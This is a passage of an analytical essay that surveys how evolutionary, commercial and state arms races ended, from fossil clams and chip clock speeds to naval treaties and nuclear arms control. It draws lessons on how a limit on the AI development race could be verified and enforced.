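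A shock can also restart a race. *Extinction and Naticid Predation of the Bivalve Chione von Mühlfeld* (Roopnarine and Beussink, 1999) describes how a more recent extinction in Florida disrupted the relationship between drilling snails and a group of clams. The snails later began to take larger clams, and the surviving clam species evolved a thicker shell. If an accident interrupted the AI race, companies or governments could use the pause to agree on a limit, but they would probably have to act before the surviving companies resumed the race.

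### Did clams replace brachiopods?

Replacement is especially hard to prove from fossils because a new group may have outcompeted the old one or moved in after something else killed it. Brachiopods resemble clams and also filter food from seawater, but they belong to a different branch of the animal kingdom. They were more diverse than clams until the mass extinction at the end of the Permian, about 252 million years ago. Clams have been more diverse for most of the time since, and many biologists used to assume that clams had won a long competition.

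In 1980, Gould and Calloway tested whether clams had gradually driven out brachiopods. They counted the genera in each group, a genus being a set of closely related species. If clams had been displacing brachiopods, one count should have fallen as the other rose, but the two tended to rise and fall together, both before and after the Permian extinction. Clams overtook brachiopods because the extinction killed a much larger share of the brachiopods, and clams then seem to have filled the space they left.

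However, competition can be real without producing a steady replacement. Miller and Sepkoski showed in 1988 that clams diversified slowly for most of their history but rapidly after the two largest mass extinctions in the study. A model in which other animals normally held clams back could reproduce this pattern. In 2015 Liow, Reitan and Harnik, using a statistical model that allowed for gaps in the fossil record, found that new brachiopod genera appeared faster when clams died out faster. They concluded that competition from clams had harmed brachiopods. Clams and brachiopods may therefore have held each other back for a long time before a catastrophe determined which would dominate.

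Even the date of the replacement depends on what researchers measure. Payne and colleagues estimated in 2014 that clams had overtaken brachiopods in total energy use more than 150 million years before brachiopod diversity declined.

Similarly, if open-weight AI models had most of the customers after a financial crash, we couldn't tell from their market share whether they had beaten closed models or had only survived the crash better. Sales records from before the crash could help settle this by showing whether closed models were already losing customers.

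### Missing losers and false endings

Species that race to extinction are easy to undercount. Suppose that equal numbers of high-investment and low-investment ostracod species appear every million years. With the durations that Martins and colleagues estimated, about ten low-investment species would be alive at any moment for each high-investment one. Someone who looked only at living species might conclude that high investment rarely evolves, even though in this example it evolves as often as low investment and the species die out sooner. Earlier tests on wild animals had this weakness because they used living species, and they had to substitute signs such as shrinking populations or conservation status for actual extinction.

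Fossils only partly solve the problem. A species that exists only briefly has fewer chances to leave fossils, and many weapons, including the newts' poison, leave no trace in rock. Most fossils also do not show why a species went extinct, so even with a complete list of the extinct species that had been in arms races, we would not know how many died out because of the race.

A long stalemate can cause the opposite mistake, making a race look finished when it isn't. Male fiddler crabs that settle disputes by waving their claws instead of fighting still have to grow the claws. Hanifin and colleagues wrote that the snakes had escaped "at least temporarily", because a new mutation or the arrival of more toxic newts could start the race again. Drilling of clams fell from 42 to 9 per cent by the late Eocene but was back at 24 per cent in the early Oligocene, so a palaeontologist whose collection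 stopped in the late Eocene would have seen only the decline.

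## How commercial races have ended

Companies leave dated records of prices, spending and patents, which make it easier than fossils do to tell whether a race stopped or rivals began competing on another trait. Commercial history also includes limits that rivals agreed to or had imposed on them.

### Chips that ran too hot

For 25 years, chip makers competed on clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second. *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip* (Gruener) traces the rise from a 5-megahertz Intel chip in 1979 to a 3.8-gigahertz one in 2004. Clock speed increased more than 750-fold over that period, doubling about every two years and seven months. In October 2004, Intel dropped a 4-gigahertz chip that it had postponed in July (Hachman, 2004, *Intel Cancels 4-GHz Pentium 4*).

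The main obstacle was heat. According to InternetNews' *Intel Abandons 4GHz Pentium Plans*, other manufacturers had similar trouble, because faster chips used more power than most companies would accept. Intel said it could make a 4-gigahertz chip but would need more resources to produce it in large numbers. The limit was therefore the point where more speed was no longer worth the extra power and resources.

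A chip's power use rises with its clock speed and with the square of its voltage, and a faster clock usually needs a higher voltage. If voltage has to rise in step with speed, doubling the speed takes 2 × 2² = 8 times the power. Under the same assumption, two processor cores that each run at 80 per cent of the original speed use 2 × 0.8³ = 1.02 times the power of one core at full speed. They can do up to 1.6 times as much work as that core if the software can divide the task between them.

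Intel chose this second route and promised chips with two cores for 2005. One of its marketing managers told CRN, in *Intel Shifts Focus From 4GHz P4 To Dual-Core Processors*, that gigahertz had been "one of the main vectors" of a chip's value, and that extra cores and larger memory caches would now count too. Clock speeds have since risen slowly to about 6 gigahertz, when at the old rate they would have passed 1,000. The race for clock speed nearly stopped, but chipmakers kept competing on computing power by building chips that do many calculations at once. Frontier developers now train their models on chips of this kind.

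### Racing over millionths of a second

Stock traders face a physical limit too, the speed of light, but they still race to be faster. If the price of share futures jumps in Chicago, related prices quoted elsewhere are briefly out of date. The fastest trader can buy at the old price before the firm that quoted it cancels the offer. Exchanges process requests one at a time, so somebody always comes first, even if everyone sees the news at the same instant.

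Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, measured these races using nine weeks of messages from the London Stock Exchange in 2015. The messages included failed attempts to trade or cancel, which ordinary market data leave out, so the researchers could identify the losers as well as the winners. On average, traders raced 537 times a day over the shares of each of Britain's 100 largest listed companies. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 millionths of a second.

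The average race between traders was worth about £2, but races made up about 22 per cent of trading in these shares. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that about $5 billion a year is at stake in the world's stock markets. Firms have paid for microwave links, undersea cables and rooftops next to exchanges to trade slightly sooner. They measured their speed in thousandths of a second a decade before the paper, and in millionths and even billionths by 2021. Approaching the physical limit on speed does little to weaken the incentive to get faster, because a trader who is first by any margin takes the whole prize, whereas a chip buyer gains little from a processor that is one per cent faster.

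This race costs other investors about £5 for every £100,000 traded, and Aquilina and colleagues calculate that removing such races would cut the cost of trading by 17 per cent. An exchange could remove the reward for being first, without limiting firms' speed, by collecting orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then processing them together. Being 5 millionths of a second faster would then matter only if news arrived in the last 5 millionths of a second of an interval, which is one 20,000th of the time.

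### Railways that ran out of investors

British railway promoters in the 1840s needed Parliament's permission to force landowners to sell, so we know how much track they planned each year. The figures below combine data from Odlyzko's *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010) and *The Railway Mania* (2012).

| Year | Miles authorised | Miles in service | Yearly revenue per mile |
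|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | 805 | 2,240 | £3,280 |
| 1845 | 2,700 | 2,536 | £3,470 |
| 1846 | 4,538 | 3,142 | £3,300 |
| 1847 | 1,354 | 3,945 | £2,870 |
| 1850 | 8 | 6,621 | £2,080 |

Well-run, profitable companies joined in by building branches and buying other lines. Promoters had promised to build for about £20,000 a mile, but the new lines usually cost 50 to 100 per cent more and earned less than expected. Between 1844 and 1850, the network tripled, but its total revenue did not quite double. An index of railway shares fell by 64 per cent between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849. Most investors lost money, though economists disagree about whether the investors were irrational.

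Railway construction continued long after investors had lost their enthusiasm. Spending peaked in 1847 at about £44 million, more than twice what Britain spent on its military, and even in 1850 it was higher than in any year before 1845. Odlyzko explains that companies preferred to finish their lines and earn a small return rather than abandon them and earn nothing. As an invented example, suppose the owners of a line have spent £20,000 a mile and need another £10,000 a mile to finish it, after which it will be worth £12,000 a mile. They will lose £18,000 a mile if they finish and £20,000 if they stop. Owners of half-built data centres might reason the same way after a crash in AI investment.

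The collapse ruined many shareholders but left the country with a railway network. In 1855 *The Economist* called the railways "an honour to our age and country" and, commercially, "great failures". Railway building later recovered. *The railway mania of the 1860s* (2022), also by Odlyzko, describes another boom that added about as much track as the one in the 1840s.

An earlier railway boom, in the 1830s, had also seemed to collapse, but Odlyzko recounts in *This time is different* (2010) that its lines turned out to be profitable a few years later. He thinks this success misled investors in the 1840s, who had recently seen gloomy forecasts proved wrong. Predicting the end of a race too early may make later warnings less believable.

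### Why so few tyre makers survived

The United States had 278 makers of car tyres in 1922, 122 in 1929 and 49 in 1950. Economists call such a rapid fall in the number of firms a shakeout. This one began while sales were growing strongly. About 8 per cent of firms left the industry each year in the years up to 1922, and about 20 per cent each year for the rest of the decade. The American car industry had a similar shakeout, in which the number of carmakers fell from 272 to 9, according to slides by the economist Klepper.

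*The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry* (Jovanovic and MacDonald, 1994) attributes the tyre shakeout to the Banbury mixer, a machine invented in 1916 that mixed rubber with chemicals. In the paper's model, such a technology makes it efficient for each firm to produce more. Firms that master it expand, the price falls, and the other firms have to leave the industry.

Klepper believed the advantage came from research. Suppose an improvement costs $10,000 to develop and saves 10 cents a tyre (again, the numbers are invented). A firm that makes a million tyres a year saves $100,000, but a firm that makes 50,000 saves only $5,000, which is less than the improvement cost to develop. Large firms therefore do more research, which lowers their costs and allows them to grow further. As they grow, the price falls until small firms can't make a profit.

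In *Submarket Dynamics and Innovation*, Buenstorf and Klepper apply this theory to the cord tyre, a more durable design whose share of sales rose from 10 per cent in 1917 to nearly 100 per cent by 1925. The design attracted many new firms, but the largest companies had the most to gain from improving it. Firms that were making cord tyres in 1920 were about half as likely as the others to leave the industry in any later year.

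Buenstorf and Klepper also searched about 12,600 tyre patents for mentions of the cord tyre and the Banbury mixer. They found 152 that mentioned the cord tyre and only 17 that mentioned Banbury, 15 of which were for his own inventions. This is good evidence that the cord tyre demanded more innovation from tyre makers, but weaker evidence that the mixer didn't matter. The mixer's manufacturer helped customers install it, which would have left them with little to patent.

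The race continued after the shakeout removed most of the competitors. Tyre makers obtained 519 patents in the 1910s and 1,649 in the 1920s, and five large companies received about four-fifths of the 1920s patents. After European firms developed the longer-lasting radial tyre, several leading American companies struggled to adapt, and by 1990 foreign companies had bought three of the four largest.

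In Klepper's model, every firm can copy the previous period's improvements for free, and the small firms still fail. Being only a few months behind the leaders may therefore not be enough for developers of open-weight AI models to survive, if the leaders can spread the cost of research over many more paying customers.

### The fastest liner and the first jets

Shipping companies competed for decades to cross the Atlantic fastest, and the record holder unofficially held the title of the Blue Riband. In July 1952 the American liner *United States* crossed in 3 days, 10 hours and 40 minutes, ten hours faster than the *Queen Mary* had in 1938. The American government had paid more than half the cost of building the *United States*, partly because the ship could carry troops in a war.

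Six years later, for the first time, more people crossed the Atlantic by air than by sea. Most of them flew in propeller aircraft, because regular jet services began only in October 1958. Jets then cut the journey to about seven or eight hours, which no ship could approach. The *Queen Mary* retired in 1967, and the *United States*, whose record no liner has beaten, stopped sailing in 1969.

It is clearer that aircraft replaced passenger liners than that clams replaced brachiopods, because travellers chose directly between ships and aircraft. In 1952, a ship designer who watched only other ships would have seen a lively race. Shipping companies moved into cruises, where passengers pay for comfort and have little reason to want speed.

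Airlines took over the race for speed across the Atlantic. From late 1977 Concorde flew from London to New York in about three and a half hours, but it used a lot of fuel and carried few passengers. Its owners retired it in 2003, and airliners today cruise at about the same speed as the jets of the 1960s. Airlines stopped well below the speed engineers could achieve, much as trees stop growing well below their greatest possible height.

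### The carmakers who promised to stop racing

American carmakers of the 1950s competed on engine power. Time's *The Horsepower Race* reported that Plymouth had announced a 200-horsepower engine for 1956 to match Ford's 202, and that average horsepower had doubled since 1930 to more than 140. Time's *Too Much Horsepower?* described a meeting of motorists where a former engineering professor called the trend "a race with death". The industry's engineers replied that deaths per mile driven had almost halved since 1941, and that powerful engines made overtaking safer.

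On 6 June 1957 the carmakers' trade group, the Automobile Manufacturers Association, voted to withdraw from racing. Time reported that the members were tired of the expense and would no longer enter stock-car races or make advertising claims that suggested speed. They also had to consider public anger over deaths in motor racing and threats of legislation in Congress, according to Jalopnik's *How The 1957 Racing Ban Killed American Factory Race Teams Overnight*.

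The agreement restricted what companies could promote, but it put no limit on engines. Power and engine size kept rising into the early 1960s, according to EBSCO, a reference publisher. Companies also stayed involved in racing by secretly supporting favoured teams and selling racing parts to the public as "optional equipment".

In June 1962 Henry Ford II, who headed both Ford and the association, publicly admitted that some car divisions, "including our own, interpreted the resolution more and more freely", according to SPEED SPORT's *NASCAR In 1962* (2023). Ford returned to racing openly, and Chrysler soon followed. General Motors officially stayed out for some years longer but kept a few secret arrangements with racing teams. The usual explanation is that GM, which sold more cars than all its rivals combined, feared an antitrust case. PontiacV8's *GM's Infamous Racing Ban of 1963*, an enthusiast's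 blog post, questions whether this was the only reason.

American Motors, the smallest of the four, kept its promise. Its sales rose strongly in the first few years after the agreement because many buyers wanted its economical Rambler, although according to Jalopnik, keeping the promise hurt its sales. An honest company may be able to survive its rivals' cheating if it sells something they don't.

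The stock-car organisation NASCAR imposed its own limit a week after Ford's announcement, allowing engines of no more than 7 litres from 1963. Unlike the trade association, NASCAR could measure engines at the track and exclude cars that broke the limit. Carmakers then looked for ways to get more power from engines of 7 litres or less.

Cooperation between the carmakers was not always in the public interest. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the four companies and the same trade association for conspiring to delay pollution controls, according to the history website Pop History Dig. The case was settled without a trial. If the accusation was right, the companies had agreed not to compete on pollution controls, which protect the public.

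### Cigarettes leave television

Congress banned cigarette commercials on American television and radio from 2 January 1971. Tobacco companies offered little resistance. In July 1969 a spokesman for their trade group told a Senate subcommittee that they were willing to end broadcast advertising by September 1970, according to a history of the law by Middle Tennessee State University.

A theory by the economist Motta suggests why an industry might welcome such a ban. If advertising mostly moves customers between brands and does little to increase total sales, a ban can raise everyone's profits. Gallet (1999), in *The Effect of the 1971 Advertising Ban on Behavior*, found that advertising had no significant effect on demand for cigarettes before or after the ban, though before the ban it had made the companies compete harder. So the companies may have been advertising mainly to keep up with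 one another, and Congress restrained them all at once.

Qi (2013), in *The impact of advertising regulation on industry*, reports that cigarette advertising spending fell sharply after the ban but passed its old level within five years, as companies moved their money to newspapers and magazines. Qi's model attributes 74 per cent of the recovery to the way competition in the industry developed and 26 per cent to learning. The companies later moved much of their spending to promotions such as discounts, and advertising fell from 82 per cent of cigarette marketing in 1970 to 21 per cent in 1990.

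The ban's effect on profits is less clear. Bihari and Seldon (2006) estimate that it reduced the companies' market power, which would make it harder to keep prices high. This fits with *Effects of a Television and Radio Advertising Ban* (1986), which found that smokers became more sensitive to price. But it also found that they became more likely to keep buying the same brand, which should have protected established companies from new ones. Share prices do not settle the question, because Lamdin's (1999) analysis of their response to the ban, in *Event Studies of Regulation and New Results*, contradicted an earlier study.

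The ban did not reduce smoking at first. The political scientist Doron pointed out in 1979 that cigarette consumption had been falling before 1971 and then began to rise, and he argued that the ban suited the industry. Consumption may have risen partly because broadcasters had been required to balance cigarette commercials with free anti-smoking messages, and most of those messages disappeared along with the commercials.

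A limit can also stop companies from competing on safety. In the late 1950s, cigarette makers raced to advertise lower tar, until the Federal Trade Commission stopped such claims in 1960. *The Ghost of Cigarette Advertising Past* (1986), an article in the magazine *Regulation*, argues that the commission's rules on health advertising halted rapid improvements in cigarette design. The improvements were probably smaller than they looked. Researchers later found that people who smoked low-tar cigarettes tended to inhale more deeply, so machine measurements of tar were a poor estimate of the harm. Similarly, AI companies that competed on safety tests could raise their scores more than they reduced the danger.

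### Why one cap held and the other did not

The cigarette ban held because breaking it was almost impossible. A company can't broadcast a commercial in secret, and a television station would have risked its licence by carrying one. By contrast, a carmaker could pass parts to a racing team without outsiders noticing, and the trade association couldn't punish it. The carmakers' agreement also depended on all of them continuing to support it, whereas a cigarette company that changed its mind after 1971 still had to obey the law.

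Under both caps, companies still competed for customers. Cigarette companies obeyed the ban and found other ways to attract smokers. This suggests two separate tests for a limit on AI development: whether anyone could detect a violation, and whether the limit would keep companies that comply from getting ahead by other means. A limit on releasing powerful models would do well on the first test, since releases are public. It might fail the second if companies could gain as much by using stronger models internally.

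### How long races outlast the warnings

People often recognised that a race was wasteful or dangerous well before it ended. Critics of the railway boom called for a halt in 1845, but Parliament authorised a record amount of track in 1846 and spending peaked in 1847. Patrick Gelsinger, an Intel executive, warned in 2001 that chips would soon produce as much heat for their size as a nuclear reactor, and Intel retreated in 2004. American motorists were asking for less powerful cars by 1955, but engines kept growing until about 1970. Stricter pollution rules, higher insurance premiums and the oil crisis of 1973 then made powerful cars less attractive. Budish, Cramton and Shim described the race in trading speed as socially wasteful in 2015, but in 2021 firms were preparing to use dedicated satellite links.

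The railway and chip races ended sooner after experts called them unsustainable, in about two years for railways and three for chips, perhaps because the racers themselves bore much of the harm. Railway investors lost their own money, and Intel had to deal with the heat its chips produced. In the other two races, much of the harm fell on people outside the industry, such as pedestrians and ordinary investors, who could not stop the race themselves. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but they give no reason to expect a race to end soon after experts call it unsustainable.

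Experts can also be wrong about where the limit lies. In 1955 some car industry officials thought that engines might reach 400 horsepower but not much more. One Ford executive said that at such levels "you step on the accelerator and just burn rubber". Better tyres, four-wheel drive and electronic controls have since made it possible to use more power, and a few cars on sale today have more than 1,000 horsepower.

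### Races that are missing from the histories

Case histories can also make races look shorter than they are, because the best-known races are often those that ended dramatically. Suppose every race has a 5 per cent chance of ending each year. Races would then last 20 years on average, and 60 per cent of those that began ten years ago would still be going. A historian who studied only the other 40 per cent would find they had lasted about five years on average.

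To avoid this mistake, researchers would have to list races before knowing how they turned out and then follow all of them. Klepper did something like this within single industries by using old trade registers, which include failed companies that are now forgotten. But the industries were not a random sample. Jovanovic and MacDonald chose tyres as "a particularly dramatic example" of a shakeout. In lasers, Buenstorf and Klepper note, the number of American producers rose for 35 years and then fell by half in ten years, so a survey in the industry's thirtieth year would have found no shakeout.

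## How arms races between states have ended

States, unlike companies, can end a race by going to war. In *Arms Races*, the political scientist Huntington (1958) listed 13 arms races since 1840 to find out when such races lead to war and when they replace it. He counted only races in which two states or alliances built up arms in peacetime in response to each other. The growth of the American navy in the 1880s doesn't qualify, because it was apparently unrelated to any other country's fleet.

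An arms race between states can end in war, in an agreement, or when one side gives up. The Federation of American Scientists reprinted Huntington's essay in 1987 and added an outcome for each of the 12 races that had ended by then. The average lengths below are calculated from Huntington's dates.

| Ending | Races | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| War | France and Germany (armies, 1911–14 and 1934–39), Soviet Union and Germany (armies, 1934–41), Germany and Britain (air forces, 1934–39), United States and Japan (navies, 1934–41) | 5 years |
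| Agreement | Argentina and Chile (navies, 1890–1902), Britain and United States (navies, 1916–30), Japan and United States (navies, 1916–22) | 11 years |
| Petered out | France and Britain (navies, 1840–66), France and Germany (armies, 1874–94), Britain against France and Russia (navies, 1884–1904), Britain and Germany (navies, 1898–1912) | 20 years |

Huntington concluded that war is more likely early in a race than late. A country about to lose its lead may attack while it is still ahead, or it may ignore the danger for years and then rearm in a panic. If the race gets past this stage, both sides come to expect regular increases in arms and find them less alarming.

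The averages seem to support him, but four of the five races that ended in war led up to the Second World War, so they are hardly independent cases. The lengths also depend on how the races are divided. France and Germany appear three times in the table, and if their rivalry were counted as one race with long pauses, it would be the longest of all and would still have led to war. Three of the seven peaceful endings also didn't last. Britain and Germany were at war within two years, the United States and Japan after 19, and France and Germany after 20.

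### Races in numbers and races in quality

Huntington also concluded that a race in numbers is more likely than a race in quality to reach a definite end, whether by war, agreement or victory. France and Germany raced in numbers before 1914 by adding soldiers. Germany added 25,000 in 1880 and 20,000 in 1890. The length of such a race is unknown in advance, but it takes more and more money and people from civilian life until the public demands an end to it by negotiation or by war.

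He compares a race in quality to a series of hundred-yard dashes, because each new weapon makes the old ones less valuable and gives the weaker side a fresh start. France had far fewer wooden warships than Britain, but it was quicker to build ironclads. In May 1861 it had 15 built or under construction, to Britain's seven. Britain then outbuilt France and led 19 to 13 by 1866. British naval spending nevertheless fell from £12.8 million in 1859 to less than £11 million in 1867, because the new ships replaced old ones.

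The Federation classed six of the twelve finished races as purely numerical. Four of those six ended in war, compared with one of the other six. This fits Huntington's argument, but three of the four wars were part of the Second World War, and the people who classified the races already knew how they had ended.

AI companies compete in both quality and quantity. Each new generation of models gives trailing companies another chance to catch up, while building data centres looks more like a competition in quantity, which the richest companies are likely to win. A lead in quality might last longer in AI than it did between navies, because AI models help with AI research, whereas an ironclad did not help its designers invent the next ship. Better models have also required more compute, so competition in quality has not kept spending down as it did for the British navy.

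### Do arms races lead to war?

Political scientists have studied how arms races end by counting disputes between states and checking how many became wars. In 1979 Michael Wallace reported a very strong link between arms races and war, which Paul Diehl could not reproduce in 1983. Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried to resolve the disagreement by combining different measures of an arms race with different lists of disputes. The row for Sample in the table shows one of those combinations.

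| Researcher | Disputes that became wars after an arms race | Disputes that became wars without one |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

The results differ partly because the researchers defined an arms race differently. Wallace combined the two countries' growth in military spending into one index, so a rapid build-up by one side could count as a race even if the other barely reacted. He also split the world wars into many pairs of countries, and these pairs supplied most of his evidence. Diehl required military spending to rise on both sides by an average of at least 8 per cent a year for three years. With his definition, the difference in how often disputes led to war with and without a race could be due to chance.

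Sample found a significant link between arms races and war with every measure, and it remained after she removed the disputed cases from the world wars. Many of the races that Wallace and Diehl had counted as peaceful were between countries that went to war within five years. But in her table, about three-quarters of the disputes that followed a race did not become wars, and more wars began without a race than with one.

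Counting only disputes could hide a benefit of arming, because a race that deters both sides from starting a dispute is missing from the data. In an invented example, 100 pairs of rivals race and 100 do not. The racing pairs have 20 disputes, five of which become wars, and the others have 60 disputes, six of which become wars. A dispute is then more likely to become a war after a race (25 per cent against 10), although the racing pairs fight fewer wars.

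Gibler, Rider and Hutchison's *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (2005) avoided this problem by identifying races between rival states from 1816 to 1993 whether or not a dispute followed. It found that races made both disputes and wars more likely, which is evidence against the view that building up arms deters conflict.

Long rivalry may explain both the arming and the fighting, and this possibility is harder to rule out. *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate* (Crescenzi and Diehl, 1998) called for tests of whether the link between arms races and war is direct, indirect or spurious. Rider, Findley and Diehl (2011) examined the years from 1816 to 2000 and argued that the link depends heavily on rivalry. Sample (2012) disagreed, after finding that build-ups on both sides made escalation to war more likely among rivals and non-rivals alike. Glaser, in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*,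 asks whether arming was a state's best option in its circumstances. If it was, the dangerous circumstances might explain the war better than the weapons do.

None of these studies can observe motives directly, though Nioutsikos, who studies the Greek-Turkish rivalry, thinks motives distinguish a race from the parallel build-ups that Smith warned about. The strategist Colin Gray published a widely used definition of an arms race in 1971, but War on the Rocks reports that he later decided nobody could define the term usefully.

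In these data, arms races are therefore moderately associated with war, but researchers still dispute the cause. This finding matters for the AI race mainly if governments treat AI as part of their own rivalry. The talks between the United States and China, covered in a later section, suggest that they do.

### Germany returns to its army

Admiral Tirpitz, who ran Germany's naval programme, wanted a fleet large enough that Britain could not fight it without heavy losses. In 1906 Britain completed the *Dreadnought*, a battleship so powerful that it made all earlier ones obsolete, including Britain's own. Many Germans welcomed this because it reduced Britain's lead. Britain had 63 of the older battleships to Germany's 26, but by 1908 it had authorised only 12 of the new type to Germany's nine.

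Germany planned to build three large ships a year from 1906 and four a year from 1908, according to the 1914-1918-online encyclopedia article *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015), but Britain built faster. Huntington calculates that Germany came closest to matching Britain in 1911, when it had 64 per cent of Britain's strength in the new ships.

Germany couldn't keep up with both Britain at sea and France and Russia on land. Its parliament, the Reichstag, rejected a new inheritance tax in 1909, largely because rich landowners opposed it. The army had grown little while the fleet expanded, and in 1911 German leaders became alarmed by the size of the French and Russian armies. According to *The Origins of German Seapower* (Weir 1982), the Reichstag returned to army spending in 1912. Tirpitz soon accepted a ratio of 16 British battleships to 10 German ones.

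Naval talks between Britain and Germany failed in February 1912 because Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war, and Britain refused. The naval race ended without a treaty, through a mixture of resource exhaustion and a decisive win for Britain. But Germany could still pay for an arms race, and it moved its effort to the one on land, which ended in war in 1914. A company might similarly slow its spending on AI because a different competitor threatens a business it needs more.

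### The Washington Treaty caps battleships

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan began large battleship programmes. In February 1922 they signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The countries scrapped many ships, including some still under construction, and agreed to build almost no new battleships for ten years.

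The Washington Treaty limited each cruiser, a warship smaller than a battleship, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but it did not limit how many a country could build. Navies soon competed by building cruisers of the maximum size. Britain, the United States and Japan agreed to limit cruiser numbers too in the London Treaty of 1930. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington Treaty, which lapsed at the end of 1936.

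Huntington thinks the treaty succeeded partly because it covered only battleships, which many people, especially in the United States, already considered outdated. Governments find it easier to limit a weapon that matters less. Britain and Germany, for example, failed to agree on the relative size of their navies before 1914 but did so in 1935, because air power had become more important to their rivalry. In the Pacific, the aircraft carrier later replaced the battleship as the most important warship. The United States and Japan had each converted two unfinished capital ships into carriers, as the treaty allowed.

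The treaty was also part of a wider settlement that covered China and ended Britain's alliance with Japan. The treaty had no inspectors, but battleships take years to build and are hard to hide. A ship's weight is harder to judge from outside, and Japan and Italy built some cruisers heavier than they declared.

Japan had accepted its lower limit for 12 years. Huntington blames the agreement's collapse on the groups that took power in Japan in the early 1930s and found the limit unacceptable. A cap on AI development could similarly fail soon after its signatories' original motives are gone, since a new chief executive or government might want to renegotiate it.

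### The nuclear race slows and then reverses

The United States tested its first atomic bomb in 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first in 1949. According to *Racing Towards Risk* (Caughley, 2025), the American stockpile peaked at 31,000 weapons in 1967 and the Soviet stockpile at about 40,000 in 1986. The two countries first agreed to limit long-range nuclear weapons in 1972, five years after the American stockpile began to shrink and 14 years before the Soviet one did.

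The 1972 agreement limited launchers, which each side could count by satellite, but not the warheads they carried. Both countries then fitted several warheads to each missile and aimed them at separate targets. This was displacement, as with the cruisers. Because a missile with many warheads can destroy several enemy missiles in their silos, the change gave both sides a reason to fire first in a crisis.

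Large reductions began with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a class of land-based missiles and let each side inspect the other. The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each and allowed 18 on-site inspections a year.

Economic strain helped bring the Soviet Union to this point. American intelligence estimates in the 1980s put its military spending at about 15 per cent or more of national output, over twice the American share. But the country had carried a heavy burden for decades, so strain alone doesn't explain why it accepted deep cuts in the late 1980s. Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in 1985 and wanted better relations with the West. Caughley emphasises that both sides had recognised that adding weapons brought no extra security if the other side did the same, and that nobody could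 win a nuclear war. These factors coincided in a single case, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

*To Arms Control or Not* (2010) compares the Soviet-American arms race with the French and British naval race of the nineteenth century, in which the two countries held no arms talks. It considers whether rivals had a standard for comparing their forces, whether they had good intelligence, and whether they connected the arms race to their wider diplomacy. Only the last explained the difference. The Soviet and American governments treated arms as central to their whole relationship, while the French and British largely kept the naval race separate from their wider relations. This result is preliminary because it comes from two cases chosen for their contrast.

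The reversal might not be permanent. Russia suspended New START in February 2023, though Russia and the United States both promised to keep to the treaty's limits. Its terms did not allow an extension beyond February 2026.

### Building the bomb after Germany stopped trying

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, began as a race against Germany. German chemists had discovered in 1938 that uranium atoms could split, and scientists who had fled Europe feared that Hitler would get a bomb first. But in 1942, when the Manhattan Project was just getting started, the German army concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war. It handed over the research, which continued as a small effort to build a reactor.

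The Americans learned this two years later, in November 1944, when an intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project soon afterwards because his reason for joining had disappeared, but almost everyone else stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, the Americans tested a bomb in July, and they dropped two on Japan in August.

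The United States started the Manhattan Project partly because it feared a German bomb. Ignorance of Germany's progress explains the project's speed only until late 1944. By then the United States had other reasons to finish. It had spent most of the project's $2 billion, it was still fighting Japan, and some officials expected the bomb to give them influence over the Soviet Union. The committee that supervised the project had discussed the Japanese fleet as a possible target as early as May 1943.

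Governments often overestimate their rivals. Huntington reports that in 1914 the Germans believed the French army had 121,000 more men than theirs, while the French believed the German army had 134,000 more. Both sides agreed about the size of other countries' armies. In 1909 Britain ordered four extra battleships because it wrongly suspected Germany of secretly building faster than announced. In 1956 exaggerated reports of Soviet aircraft production helped persuade Congress to give the American air force an extra $900 million.

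An AI company that justifies its speed by pointing to a rival could make the same mistake. Better information about the rival would help only if the company had no other strong reasons to continue, such as investors who expect a return.

### What the agreements needed

Arms races seldom end by agreement. Coe and Dalton (2023) note that states have attempted comprehensive limits on arming only between the world wars and at the beginning of the Cold War. Narrower agreements are more common, and Huntington finds that they are more likely to succeed, by which he means last at least about five years.

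Most successful agreements limited something governments could count. A government can decide how many ships to build but not what its scientists will discover. Huntington accepted that limiting numbers would push competition towards quality, which he considered safer because he expected races in quality to keep rivals roughly equal. This reasoning may not apply to AI, where more capable models could themselves be the main danger.

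How much inspection an agreement needed depended on what the parties could hide. Limits on battleships needed none, and satellites could count missile silos, but inspectors had to visit to check how many warheads a missile carried. A trained AI model is a file that a company can copy in secret. The largest data centres are much easier to find, but it is hard to tell from outside what their chips are doing.

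The rivals also had to settle the dispute behind the race or find the burden of the race about equally hard to bear. Argentina and Chile did both. They agreed to restrict arms spending in 1899 but began preparing for war again when a border dispute flared up two years later. In August 1901 Chile's president told the American envoy that Chile must either use its weapons or reduce them. Argentina was also under severe financial strain. In 1902 the two countries limited their navies and sent the remaining border disputes to arbitration.

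When only one side feels the strain of an arms race, the other may refuse to limit it. In 1899 Russia, whose finances were in trouble, proposed a five-year freeze on military budgets. A German delegate replied that the German people were "not crushed beneath the weight of expenditures and taxes".

*Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe* (Lippert, 2025) examines 29 agreements on non-nuclear forces made in Europe since 1918. In 22 of them, the stronger side kept its relative strength. Lippert proposes that the stronger side will accept a reduction only if maintaining its superiority strains its resources, it sees the region as fairly safe, and it sees the military balance as unstable.

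These conditions correctly predicted the result in 23 of the 29 cases, only one more than always predicting that the stronger side would give up nothing. The theory identified four of the seven exceptions, but it also predicted three reductions that didn't happen. The study includes only agreements that states made, so it can't show whether strain makes an agreement more likely.

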